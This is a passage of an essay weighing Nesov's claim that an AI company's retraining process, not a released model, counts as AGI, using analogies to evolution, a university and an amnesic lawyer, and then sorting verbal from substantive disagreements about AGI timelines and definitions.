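Hardly anyone calls natural selection intelligent, although it produced eyes, wings and human brains. Its slowness may be one reason. To test this, we can imagine it running a million times as fast, so that a change that took 500,000 years takes six months. Anyone who would then call it intelligent was objecting to its speed, while anyone who still would not must have another reason, perhaps that nobody can direct natural selection at a particular problem. That reason does not apply to an AI company's process, which people or models can direct at accountancy or bridge design. So our reluctance to call evolution intelligent is only weak evidence against Nesov's view.

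A university is a better comparison for the claim that a process can learn. If nobody on its staff knows a new subject, it can hire and train people, and be doing research in that subject a few years later. But the ability to learn might belong entirely to its members. To match Nesov's case, suppose nobody can acquire a deep skill after graduating, and every six months the university replaces its whole staff with a new class trained on courses the old staff designed. It would still take up new subjects, one class after another. Each person is trained only once, so the improvement from class to class has to belong to the university. People may still hesitate to call the university an intelligence, because it has no thoughts apart from those of its members.

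Consider a lawyer who cannot form lasting memories. She reasons well and keeps a notebook. Twice a year, a clinic reads it and gives her the skills her recent cases required. If parliament passes a new law in March, she has to reread it every morning. She can apply it if it resembles laws she knows, but a completely unfamiliar area of law remains difficult until the clinic's next session.

Most of us would say that the lawyer is intelligent, with or without the clinic. Real cases of amnesia support this. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but his score on intelligence tests remained above average. This is a problem for Nesov's view, because it suggests that the released model could be the AGI and the process merely maintains it.

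He would have to answer that a language model is less able than the lawyer to handle unfamiliar problems. If she could not handle cases outside the areas the clinic had prepared her for, we would give the clinic more of the credit. So whether we credit the model or the process depends partly on how well the model handles unfamiliar problems before anyone retrains it.

The time between sessions also matters. If the clinic treated the lawyer every night, she would hardly differ from anyone else, and if it treated her every 20 years, she would spend most of her career out of date. There is no particular interval at which the lawyer and the clinic together become a general learner, so a continuous measure such as Legg and Hutter's fits this case better than a definition with a threshold.

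### Which disagreements are about words

Suppose Nesov and the Patel of 2025 both expected an AI company to be building its models without human researchers in 2028. They also expected that a released model would be unable to learn to read the biologist's slides, but that its successor could. Nesov would call the company's process an AGI, and Patel would say that AGI had not arrived. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because they would expect the same events.

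Much of the argument over whether AGI already exists is about what counts as AGI. Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. Both know how much text the models are trained on and how many kinds of request they can handle.

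Whether a process is called AGI can still matter in practice if a contract depends on it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained a clause that AGI would trigger, and Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. When a journalist asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the label no longer affected that agreement and called it more of a mission-related or spiritual concept.

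Other disagreements are about what will happen, although the shared vocabulary can hide them. Nesov expects the first prototypes of prosaic self-improvement in 2027, the same year that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects superintelligence. Someone could describe both as forecasts of AGI in 2027, but Nesov means a process that repairs its models' weaknesses one generation at a time, and Kokotajlo means AI that is better than any human expert. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50 per cent, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

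Erdil also predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Patel has proposed a related measure, how quickly an AI masters a game it has never seen. Whether the model or the process is the AGI depends more on how the AI learned the game than on whether it wins. If developers had to train a new model on strategy games first, the result would fit Nesov's account. If a released model with fixed weights went from beginner to expert at an unfamiliar and difficult game within a few days, Nesov would lose his main reason for calling the process, rather than the model, the AGI.
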